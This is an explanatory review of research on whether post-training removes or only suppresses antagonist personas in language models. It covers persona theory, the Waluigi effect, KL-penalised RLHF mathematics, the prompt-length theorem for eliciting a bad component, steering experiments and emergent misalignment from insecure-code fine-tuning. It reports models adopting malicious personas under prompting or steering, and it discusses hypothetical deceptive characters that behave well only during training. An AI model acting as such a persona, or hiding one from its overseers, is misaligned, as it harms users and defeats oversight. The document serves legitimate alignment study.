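# Can antagonist personas be removed from a language model, or only suppressed?

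## What is an antagonist persona, and what would count as removing it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue documents from a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on conversations and reward the responses they want, until it behaves as a helpful assistant. Both phases adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

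An antagonist persona is a character with traits, such as malice, deceit or contempt for the user, that oppose those the developer wants. A base model learns to imitate swindlers, bullies and murderous computers along with doctors and librarians, because it is trained to predict text by and about all of them. Post-training makes the assistant the character that users normally meet, but its effect on the other characters is less clear. Developers want to know whether any kind of training can remove an antagonist persona from the weights, or only make it harder to reach. The difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since a new owner can remove the filters and train the model again.

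### How one network comes to hold many characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a short story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. It has to keep track of similar things to continue a politician's speech or an argument on a forum. Marks and colleagues use the word "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way.

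*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because their values stay the same. So a model has an antagonist persona if it shows contempt for the user on topics as different as cooking and tax, but one rude reply is not enough.

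A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if it is given a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and left to fill in the Assistant's lines. Post-training changes those lines, but Marks and colleagues hold that the Assistant remains a character the network simulates, only a far more detailed one. In the formal version of their persona selection model, pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over personas, and with it many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses that predicted the trained response and taking it from those that predicted the opposite. The outcome is still a distribution, so chance and context still affect which Assistant appears in a given conversation.

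One of their illustrations uses Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic. They started the model's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal and let the model continue. It gave its goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories of AI takeover. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that, so the goal presumably came from pretraining text. The example bears on where villains come from, but not on how often they appear unprompted, because the opening words prompted this one.

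Emergent misalignment is better evidence. It occurs when fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of data) on something narrowly bad, such as insecure computer code, leads a model to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This fits the persona account, because a person who plants security holes on purpose is more likely than most to be malicious in general. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that such training may also damage the mechanisms that keep characters distinct, in which case the change would be only partly a switch to a worse character.

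Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme is the view that all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour belongs to the simulated character, and the network has no goals of its own. At the other is the view that the network has its own alien goals, which the Assistant character conceals. If anything like the second view were right, a developer could remove every hostile persona and still have a hostile system. Removing personas addresses one source of bad behaviour, which present evidence suggests is an important one.

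### The Waluigi effect

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) had already made the more pessimistic claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the amiable Luigi in Nintendo's games.

Nardo offers three reasons and regards them as one explanation in different words. First, rules usually appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a strong statement that a character never lies is some evidence that the story contains lying. Second, describing a character takes more information than inverting one. Once training has located the traits of a polite, honest and considerate assistant, reversing those traits is enough to specify the opposite character. Third, stories pair heroes with antagonists, and a reader who has met the hero can often guess what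 the antagonist will be like.

The claim has a weaker and a stronger part. The weaker part, that the opposite character remains available after training, seems well supported. Marks and colleagues describe a result that fits it, in which researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, and it behaved like the evil Terminator of the first when the prompt gave the year as 1984. The stronger part, that training makes that character easier to reach than it was before, is better read as a conjecture. Testing it requires comparing the same model on the same prompts before and after training. Nardo relied mostly on theoretical argument and on transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot turning hostile, which do not provide that comparison. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) nonetheless treats the effect as an empirical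 phenomenon and offers a formal mechanism for it.

### Activation directions

Much of the evidence about personas comes from a model's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer produces for every word or piece of a word the model reads or writes. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers change together, and some directions track a recognisable feature. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that if you draw a perpendicular from the point to a line along one of these directions, the position where it lands reflects how strongly the feature is present.

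To find a persona direction, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, have a model answer the same question twice, once under instructions to be (say) evil and once under instructions to be humane. They average the activations over each answer, subtract, and average the differences over $N$ questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{target}} - \bar h_i^{\,\text{counterpart}}\right)$$

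Each pair uses the same question, so most of the content related to its topic cancels out, leaving mainly the difference in character.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it writes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this with a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant character. When prompted to be a resentful cyberbully, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B planned to torment people from untraceable accounts. When steered towards the assistant end, it answered the same request with little more than the remark that successful people on social media can be annoying. Steering didn't change the weights, so whatever produced the bully was still in the model.

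### Knowing about a villain, writing one and acting as one

Suppose a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages, tells a model to be a financial adviser who despises clients and wants to ruin them. A user who doesn't know this asks where to put their savings.

A model can use what it has learned about such crooked advisers to explain to a regulator how they work, write one into a scene for a novelist, or act as one and tell the user with the savings to put everything into a worthless scheme. Removal targets only the last of these. Li and colleagues draw much the same line. In their account, a model that has lost a persona may still describe it, and their scoring does not count mere discussion of objectionable conduct as expression of the persona.

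Writing about a villain is easier to distinguish from acting as one in principle than in measurement, because a score for evil content cannot by itself separate the two. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), steering a model along an "evil" direction led it to continue a sentence about a man named Alex by describing him as a remorseless psychopath who enjoys torture. A judge model gave the passage 94.8 out of 100 for evil, but the passage is a third-person story about a villain, and nobody in the conversation is its victim.

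Writing a character and acting as one are also not independent inside the network. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, after which its Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. If writing and acting share mechanisms, a method that targets the acting may well damage the model's fiction too.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model that plays a character also represents the character's beliefs as true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, then used probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to see which statements the model represented as true. The model took on the figure's identity in 98.4% of answers, but the false beliefs of the figure's era moved only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for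 false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When the researchers challenged those beliefs, the model stood by them 14.2% of the time. In a version of the model with emergent misalignment, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 0.28 on the same scale, and the model stood by false claims 56% of the time. The researchers caution that the probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than anything like belief, and the two sets of statements differ in content. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that playing a character and taking on its dispositions are different states of the network.

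Beckmann and Butlin use a similar distinction between shallow roles and personas proper. They note that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a more deeply induced Voldemort does not. But the user with the savings loses just as much by following ruinous advice whether the act is shallow or deep, so both count as acting here. Depth may matter to the developer, since a shallow act probably draws on the general ability to follow instructions, which nobody wants to remove.

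### Four standards

A claim that a method "removes" a persona can mean at least four things. They run from weak to strong, and each includes the ones before it:

1. Default absence: the persona does not appear in ordinary use.
2. Inaccessibility: no prompt in a stated set brings it out.
3. Durability: it stays away after further training.
4. Removal: it is no easier to restore than in a comparable model that never had it.

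A model that meets the first three and fails the fourth has a suppressed persona, perhaps a very well suppressed one.

**Default absence** means that the persona doesn't appear when the model has no system prompt or an ordinary one. A user who asks about savings, for example, gets sensible advice. Ordinary post-training aims for this and largely achieves it. But we can infer little from default absence about how the model behaves when asked to adopt the persona. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't act like a cyberbully by default, but it did when prompted to.

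**Inaccessibility.** Now the system prompt that describes the ruinous adviser is in place, and the user must still get sensible advice. Li and colleagues give this a formal definition. For a persona $p$, let $C(p)$ be the set of system prompts that describe $p$ and request it, and $X(p)$ the set of questions that give it an opening, such as the one about savings. A score $s_p(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly a response $y$ to question $x$ expresses the persona. The expected expression in a model with weights $\theta$ is the average score over the responses the model might give:

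$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\left[s_p(x,y)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over responses. The persona is $\varepsilon$-inaccessible if

$$E_p(\theta; c, x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in C(p) \text{ and } x \in X(p).$$

The condition covers every prompt and every question, so a model fails if even one prompt brings out the persona, however good its average. In practice no one can try every combination, and the benchmark that Li and colleagues built on the definition reports averages over 250 combinations of instruction and question. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a model can pass while giving one fully ruinous answer in a hundred, which would affect ten thousand people over a million such conversations. A model that produces gibberish would also pass, so the definition needs a separate check that the answers are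 still good.

The larger limitation is that $C(p)$ contains system prompts that openly ask for the persona, but not interventions on activations or long conversations that drift towards the ruinous adviser. In Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a system prompt asked Google's Gemma-3-27B for a sadistic persona. The model refused and wrote about empathy and connection. When the researchers steered its activations slightly, it fully adopted the persona in response to the same prompt. This is one pair of transcripts, but it shows that a model can refuse a particular prompt while the persona remains intact.

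Li and colleagues count unlearning as successful when the persona becomes inaccessible in this sense. That is a reasonable target, but it is the second standard, not the fourth.

To test **durability**, someone further trains the model that would not play the ruinous adviser, then tries the system prompt again. The further training might be hostile, with examples of ruinous advice, or innocent, with bookkeeping exercises. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour by several methods, and then retrained the models on either the original bad data or 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning.

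Their results show why durability needs its own test: the method that works best at first may not work best after retraining. One of their models, built on Qwen3-4B, had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. Their reinforcement-learning method reduced the cheating rate to 1.6%, compared with 3.9% for plain fine-tuning on correct answers. But plain fine-tuning held up better after extensive retraining on the bad data. In most of their other settings, the reinforcement-learning method was more durable, and cheating on a test is a habit rather than a persona.

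The fourth standard, **removal**, compares the treated model with a similar one that never had the ruinous adviser. Durability tests need this comparison because enough examples can teach almost any capable model to give ruinous advice, so failure after heavy retraining proves little by itself. Researchers train both models on the same examples and count how many each needs before it gives such advice. If the treated model relapses after fifty and the other needs five thousand, the adviser was in the weights all along. If the counts match, there is no sign that anything was left to recover.

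It is hard to find a clean model to compare with the treated one. When researchers have implanted a fault on purpose, they can use the model as it was before, though even that may not be clean. GPT-OSS-20B, another model that He and colleagues used, already switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one 26.1% of the time before they taught it to cheat. For a persona learned in pretraining, someone would have to train a second model from scratch on text without it. Minder and colleagues trained something close, a model with 3 billion parameters that learned nothing directly from the documents a classifier had marked as harmful. But such a filter selects harmful text in general, and a model can also learn what it needs for a harmful persona from harmless text. If it understands finance, deception and contempt, and follows instructions, it might play a ruinous financial adviser from a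 description alone. If Nardo is right that a character is easy to invert, a model thoroughly trained to be a good adviser would turn into a bad one even more easily. The clean model may therefore also pick up the persona quickly, and a treated model could match it while remaining easy to corrupt.

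## Does theory say that post-training can only suppress?

The belief that post-training can only suppress an antagonist persona rests on two mathematical arguments. The first shows that the best possible result of a common kind of reinforcement learning still gives some probability to every response the original model could give. The second treats the model as a mixture of characters and shows that a long enough prompt can bring back any character that still has some weight in the mixture. The mathematics is sound in both, but neither argument shows that removal is impossible. The first is less relevant to personas than it seems, and the second assumes that the antagonist is a separate part of the model.

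### Reward training with a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model scores responses by how much people would like them, and the developer trains the language model to earn high scores. If the score were all that counted, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring response every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original probability of a response $y$, $\pi(y)$ its new probability and $r(y)$ its reward. The aim is to maximise

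$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. A multiplier $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities summing to one, and setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

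Rearranging gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the total one. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. No other distribution does as well. In the proof that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives, $J$ equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are the same.

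Suppose a base model gives ruinous advice 1% of the time when asked where to put some savings. Ruinous advice earns a reward 2 lower than sound advice, and $\beta$ is 0.2. At the optimum, the odds of ruinous advice shrink by a factor of $e^{2/0.2}=e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which leaves about one ruinous answer in 2.2 million. A bigger gap in reward would make such answers rarer, but no finite gap would make them impossible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the starting model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum.

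This result is weaker than it sounds, because the last step of a language model's computation converts scores into probabilities that are all positive. Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, gives every villainous sentence some probability. If removal meant zero probability, no language model could lack a persona. Removal should instead be judged by comparison with a model that never had the persona, and the formula includes no such model.

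Under the formula, if two ruinous answers earn the same low reward, training divides their probabilities by the same amount, so their odds relative to each other don't change. Everything the base model had learned about how a crooked adviser talks, which schemes he favours and how he flatters a client would survive intact, though the answers that reveal it would have a tiny fraction of their former probability. That is pure suppression, because a model that had never learned about crooked advisers would have no reason to get those relative odds right.

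However, the formula covers only one kind of post-training. Korbak and colleagues consider a hard rule that a chatbot must never curse, which they represent by multiplying the probability of any text with a curse by zero, so the ideal result gives cursing zero probability. They also note that ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, pulls it towards the distribution of the examples, and this target doesn't include the original model. If the examples contained no villains, a model that matched their distribution perfectly would produce none either. Developers stop training long before a model matches the examples perfectly, but the theory of supervised training doesn't support the claim that post-training can only suppress.

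### From responses to characters

The formula compares responses to a single prompt. To say what happens when the prompt changes, the pessimistic argument needs a further assumption, which is that the model is a mixture of characters whose weights shift as it reads. With an antagonist of weight $\alpha$ and a good assistant, the probability of any stretch of text $s$ is

$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s).$$

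By Bayes' rule, the odds on the antagonist after the model has read $s$ are

$$\log\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)}=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

The first term is the starting point. The second is the evidence, which depends on how much better the antagonist predicts the text than the assistant does. Evidence in this form adds up and is measured in nats. A tenth of a nat raises the antagonist's odds by about 10%.

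An antagonist with a weight of 1% starts at log-odds of $\log(0.01/0.99)$, about −4.6. If everything it writes receives a reward 2 lower than what the assistant writes, and $\beta$ is 0.2, training subtracts $2/\beta = 10$ and leaves the log-odds at −14.6. If someone then writes a prompt in the antagonist's manner, and each token (a word or piece of a word) adds 0.1 nats, the log-odds return to zero after 146 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The model is then equally likely to continue as the antagonist or as the assistant. Before training, this would have taken 46 tokens. So training made the antagonist 22,000 times less likely, but an attacker needs only a hundred more tokens to reverse that, and doubling the reward gap would add only another hundred.

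This conclusion doesn't follow from the formula for the optimum. A model could give ruinous advice at random, one time in a hundred, whatever the prompt contains. Training would reduce the rate to one in 2.2 million but never to zero, as the formula requires, yet no prompt could raise it again because the rate doesn't depend on the prompt. Real models do respond to context, so whether the conclusion holds for them depends on how closely their response resembles that of a mixture.

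### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the mixture argument into a theorem. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, and rate a model by the expected score of its next sentence. The theorem assumes that:

- the model is a mixture in which, before any prompt, the bad component has a weight $\alpha$ greater than zero;
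- the bad component stays bad, with an expected score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after every possible prompt;
- the two components stay distinguishable, so that however many sentences the bad component has already written, the next one supplies on average more than $d$ nats of evidence for it (Wolf and colleagues call this quantity $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the penalty).

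Then for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

The proof samples the prompt from the bad component. A run of $n$ sentences from that component supplies more than $nd$ nats of evidence for it on average, so at least one such run must supply that much. A long enough run outweighs any starting disadvantage, and the whole model then behaves like its bad component. The length needed depends on $\alpha$ only through the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so making the antagonist a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 nats to the evidence needed, which is less than a sentence and a half at 5 nats a sentence.

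Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer begins the conversation with a fixed prompt to encourage good behaviour, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the prompt's length. If the developer samples $n$ responses and shows only the best, the attacker needs a further $\log(n)/d$ sentences.

The result's assumptions are narrower than their abstract suggests. The abstract presents the result as covering, within the framework, any behaviour that the model has some finite chance of showing. The model that gives ruinous advice at random has such a chance, but it doesn't meet the assumptions because it contains no component with a fixed weight that keeps giving such advice sentence after sentence. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so the first assumption alone establishes very little and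 the argument depends on the other two. The second assumption also excludes one of the most worrying antagonists, a patient deceiver who behaves well until an opportunity comes, because such a character would score well after most prompts.

Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so to test the theory they fine-tuned a model on disagreeable statements as a stand-in. They then gave prompts written by the stand-in to the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF. The chat model's predictions converged on the stand-in's, and it stopped behaving well after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values implied. A system prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

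The experiment is less convincing because its result depended on how the statements were separated. In the prompts that worked, the statements were placed between the special markers that Llama 2 uses to open and close a user's turn. When ordinary line breaks separated them instead, the chat model resisted, and the researchers used that version where they needed an example of a well-behaved component. It is not obvious why the separators should matter so much if the bad statements themselves were the evidence.

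The fitted value of $d$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model, so they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and perhaps easier to reach. This would be a version of Nardo's claim that training a model to be good makes the opposite character easier to elicit. In the savings example, five times as much evidence per token would bring the trained antagonist back after 29 tokens, compared with 46 for the untrained one. But the pretrained model was given line breaks where the chat model was given turn markers, and this formatting could explain some or all of the difference in $d$.

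Later theoretical papers with similar titles mostly address other questions. For instance, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the maximum reward a model can gain for a given divergence from the original model. That limit doesn't directly tell us whether a prompt can undo the training.

### Does context work like evidence?

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the mixture view in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained small models from scratch on symbols from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on one source alone. They then filled the prompt with examples from each source in turn and measured how quickly the models picked up the pattern. By fitting a Bayesian curve to the results, they could separately estimate the weight a source had before any examples and how well the models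 could still predict that source once the examples had identified it.

Light fine-tuning mostly changed the weights, which is consistent with the pessimistic argument. Heavier fine-tuning also made the models worse at predicting the four neglected sources, so it had damaged their knowledge of those sources. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, affected knowledge of every source, including the preferred one. In these toy models, post-training could do more than suppress, though larger models needed more post-training before the weights shifted.

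With a real model the result was closer to pure suppression. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three personality tests. Instruction tuning lowered the starting weight of the unwanted behaviour, but prompts packed with examples still brought it out. They suggest the reason may be that instruction tuning uses too little computing power compared with pretraining. If so, the result could be different for a model given far more computing power in post-training. The split between weight and knowledge also depends on the Bayesian curve used to estimate it. Curves with no Bayesian assumptions fitted the real models about equally well, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

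More direct evidence on antagonists comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a psychopath, a narcissist or a Machiavellian would, and did the same for two nihilistic personas. They also steered the model's activations towards or away from each persona. Their equation for the log-odds of the persona is

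$$\log o = a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $m$ is the strength of steering, $b$ the starting log-odds and $N$ the number of examples (here $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants, unrelated to those of Wolf and colleagues). The equation predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become the more likely of the two, with a correlation of 0.97.

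This is good support for the idea that evidence for a persona builds up over a prompt and the model then switches to it quite suddenly. But the model only had to answer yes or no to statements about itself, which is much less than showing contempt for the user across unrelated questions. Bigelow and colleagues considered just two alternatives at a time, the persona and everything else, so the good fit doesn't show that a model contains many separate characters.

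Their equation changes the worked example too. The exponent $1-\alpha$ is below one, so each new example adds less than the one before. The prompt length needed to overcome log-odds of −14.6 turns out to be very sensitive to this:

| How the evidence builds up | Tokens needed for even odds |
|---|---|
| Every token supplies 0.1 nats | 146 |
| The first token supplies 0.1 nats and the total grows with the square root of length | about 21,000 |
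| The first token supplies 0.1 nats and each later one supplies 1% less than the one before | never, since the total stays below 10 nats |

Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds for the second kind of decline, but requires longer prompts. It fails for the third, where the evidence runs out. Bigelow and colleagues' fit favours the second kind, but their experiment used at most 128 examples, so it provides little evidence about prompts many times longer.

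A model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, also caps the evidence, but this cap gives little protection when the window is long. At a steady 0.1 nats per token, a window of 100,000 tokens can hold 10,000 nats of evidence. To offset that much evidence with $\beta$ at 0.2, training would need a reward gap of about 2,000, compared with 2 in the example.

Post-training also does not strengthen or weaken all characters together. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared several models before and after training and found that the average strength of persona effects ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its original level. In the open model OLMo-3, fine-tuning on examples strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of persona attribute and task, but weakened the contrast between genders in all three tasks. Describing post-training as simply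 reducing one character's weight leaves out much of what happens.

### Training need not reach the optimum

The formula describes the best possible result, and real training may stop short of it or reach a different one. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. There is no particular reason to expect a model stopped early to have the probabilities that the formula gives.

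Training may also be unable to reach the optimum. When the reward is pass or fail, the optimum is the original model with all failing responses filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network may be unable to represent that distribution. With a small $\beta$, training then tends towards a model that repeats a few passing responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same kind of formula that the penalty prevents this loss of variety. Its conclusion holds for the exact optimum, but the two papers disagree on whether a real network can reach it.

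A small calculation suggests that the penalty does very little to protect an antagonist. Once ruinous advice is down to one answer in 2.2 million, if training scrambled everything the model had learned about giving it, so that the remaining ruinous answers were 10 nats away from the originals, the overall divergence would rise by only about 0.000005 nats. That is negligible next to a reward gap of 2. The reward has almost no influence either, because RLHF scores responses that the model itself produces, and it would hardly ever produce a ruinous one. Neither part of the objective does much to preserve or erase the crooked adviser. Whether he survives depends on how the shared weights change as the model learns other things, which the formula does not describe.

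Similarly, the objective doesn't constrain how the model responds to prompts that never come up in training, so what happens on them is an empirical question. The model's good behaviour might carry over to them, which would make the antagonist harder to reach than the theory implies, or training might leave the antagonist as easy to reach as before, or make it easier.

### Are antagonists attractor states?

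Wolf and colleagues consider someone who is trying to bring out bad behaviour. Nardo conjectured that antagonists are attractor states, meaning that even an ordinary conversation will eventually fall into one and is unlikely to return. Nardo's reasoning is that a villain may pretend to be good, so polite replies never rule out a villain, whereas a single rude reply rules out a good character. Nardo noted that in the Bing transcripts, the chatbot never became friendly again after turning hostile.

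One commenter on the post answered with a toy example in which the hero always writes A, the villain writes A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. The hero is twice as likely as the villain to write A, so each A doubles the odds in the hero's favour. The chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, which is the chance that the character was the villain to begin with. Nardo's argument had left out that good behaviour is evidence of a good character.

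Another commenter tried to defend the conjecture by assuming that the model has a short memory. If its context holds only the last ten letters, the probability it assigns to the villain never falls below 1 in 1,025, however long the run of As. A B will therefore appear eventually, and if the villain writes only B once exposed, the model will then be stuck. Nardo accepted that the collapse was not inevitable, and added that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word for ever.

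This rescues the conjecture only if the memory is very short. With a window of a thousand letters, the floor on the villain's probability is about 1 in $10^{301}$, so nobody will ever see the B. A weaker form of the conjecture might still hold. Bigelow and colleagues found that models give less than full weight to evidence that arrives in many small pieces. If that also applies to good behaviour, a long polite conversation would count for less than it should, while one shocking line might count in full.

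The formal theory mostly points the other way, though. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for conversations, in which the model's well-behaved replies strengthen the good component, so the user must supply more bad text to offset them. The anecdotes are also mixed. One commenter used a role-play prompt to get a single harmful answer out of ChatGPT and found that it behaved well again at the next request, though this was not a careful test. Others pointed out that fiction has plenty of good characters who pretend to be bad.

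### Does training select among existing characters?

A second dispute in the comments was about what RLHF does to a villain who behaves well during training. Nardo asked readers to imagine a thousand characters inside the model. In this scenario, training eliminates the ones that misbehave, and the rest see this and become deceptive to survive.

The formula for the optimum supports part of this story. Suppose a model is divided equally between a sincere assistant, an open villain and a villain who behaves perfectly throughout training. Training nearly eliminates the open villain, so the other two each rise from a third of the model to about half. The hidden villain's odds against the sincere assistant don't change, because the two earn the same reward. Even a villain who gives the good response only half the time loses just half its odds, roughly, in the example with a gap of 2 and a $\beta$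 of 0.2, whereas an open villain's odds would fall 22,000-fold. What remains of the half-pretending villain behaves well on the training prompts, but the formula doesn't determine what it does on other prompts.

However, nothing in the formula makes the surviving characters become deceptive. One critic argued that this would happen only if training somehow strengthened deceptive characters more than sincere ones. A character that never shows itself in training receives no feedback, so it cannot benefit from rewards it would have earned. Another commenter rejected the idea of a population of characters. On that view, the network has a single set of beliefs about which character it is, and training gradually adjusts those beliefs rather than selecting among characters.

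*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* offers some support for selection. Persona directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the same traits after post-training, which suggests that post-training works with traits the model already has rather than building characters from nothing. This doesn't settle the dispute in the comments, because a single set of beliefs that changes gradually could also keep its old directions.

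Training might also create an antagonist that did not exist before. One commenter proposed that a network could tie good behaviour to an internal quantity that happens to be positive throughout training. If an unusual prompt made the quantity negative, the same weights might produce the opposite behaviour, which training would never correct because it would never occur during training. In support, the commenter had trained a small agent to balance a pole and found that it failed when an extra input moved far from its usual value. But dropping the pole is incompetence, which is different from pursuing the opposite goal. The discussion ended with a plan to look for the effect in a language model trained with RLHF.

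## Is an antagonist persona still inside a model after post-training?

Theory does not settle what happens to an antagonist persona once post-training has made it rare, so researchers have looked for it in models' activations. They have found features that produce villainous behaviour in assistants that behave well by default, and these features probably existed before any harmful fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the features form a complete stored character or are general parts from which further training can build one.

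### The insecure-code experiment

Much of this research began when Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 (also published in *Nature* in 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security hole. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

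Two controls help to explain the result. The first fine-tunes the model on secure code, to test whether training on any code would have the same effect. When Costa and Vicente repeated this comparison in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4o's alignment score started at 93 out of 100, rose to 96 after training on secure code, and fell to 68 after training on insecure code. The second control keeps the insecure code but presents it as material for a security course. Betley and colleagues found that most of the broad misalignment disappeared with this framing. The code is nearly the same with or without the framing, so the cause seems to be what the code implies about its author, as the persona account suggests.

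The second control does not work in every model. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on both datasets. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also produces the effect. They then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, or features. Theirs used 64 features at a time from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They trained it on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it read pretraining documents, because they expected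 the important features to have formed in pretraining.

They gave the model 44 questions before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked its features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while making at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. In web text it responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. One example in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) is a wartime transcript in which a German pilot laughs about firing on a crowd in a market square. In chat logs the feature responds to prompts telling the assistant to become a character without rules. Wang and colleagues used the feature's peak activity to distinguish these prompts from ordinary requests,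 with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for distinguishing them from jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that do not rely on a character. The feature therefore seems to track a type of character more than harmful requests in general. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

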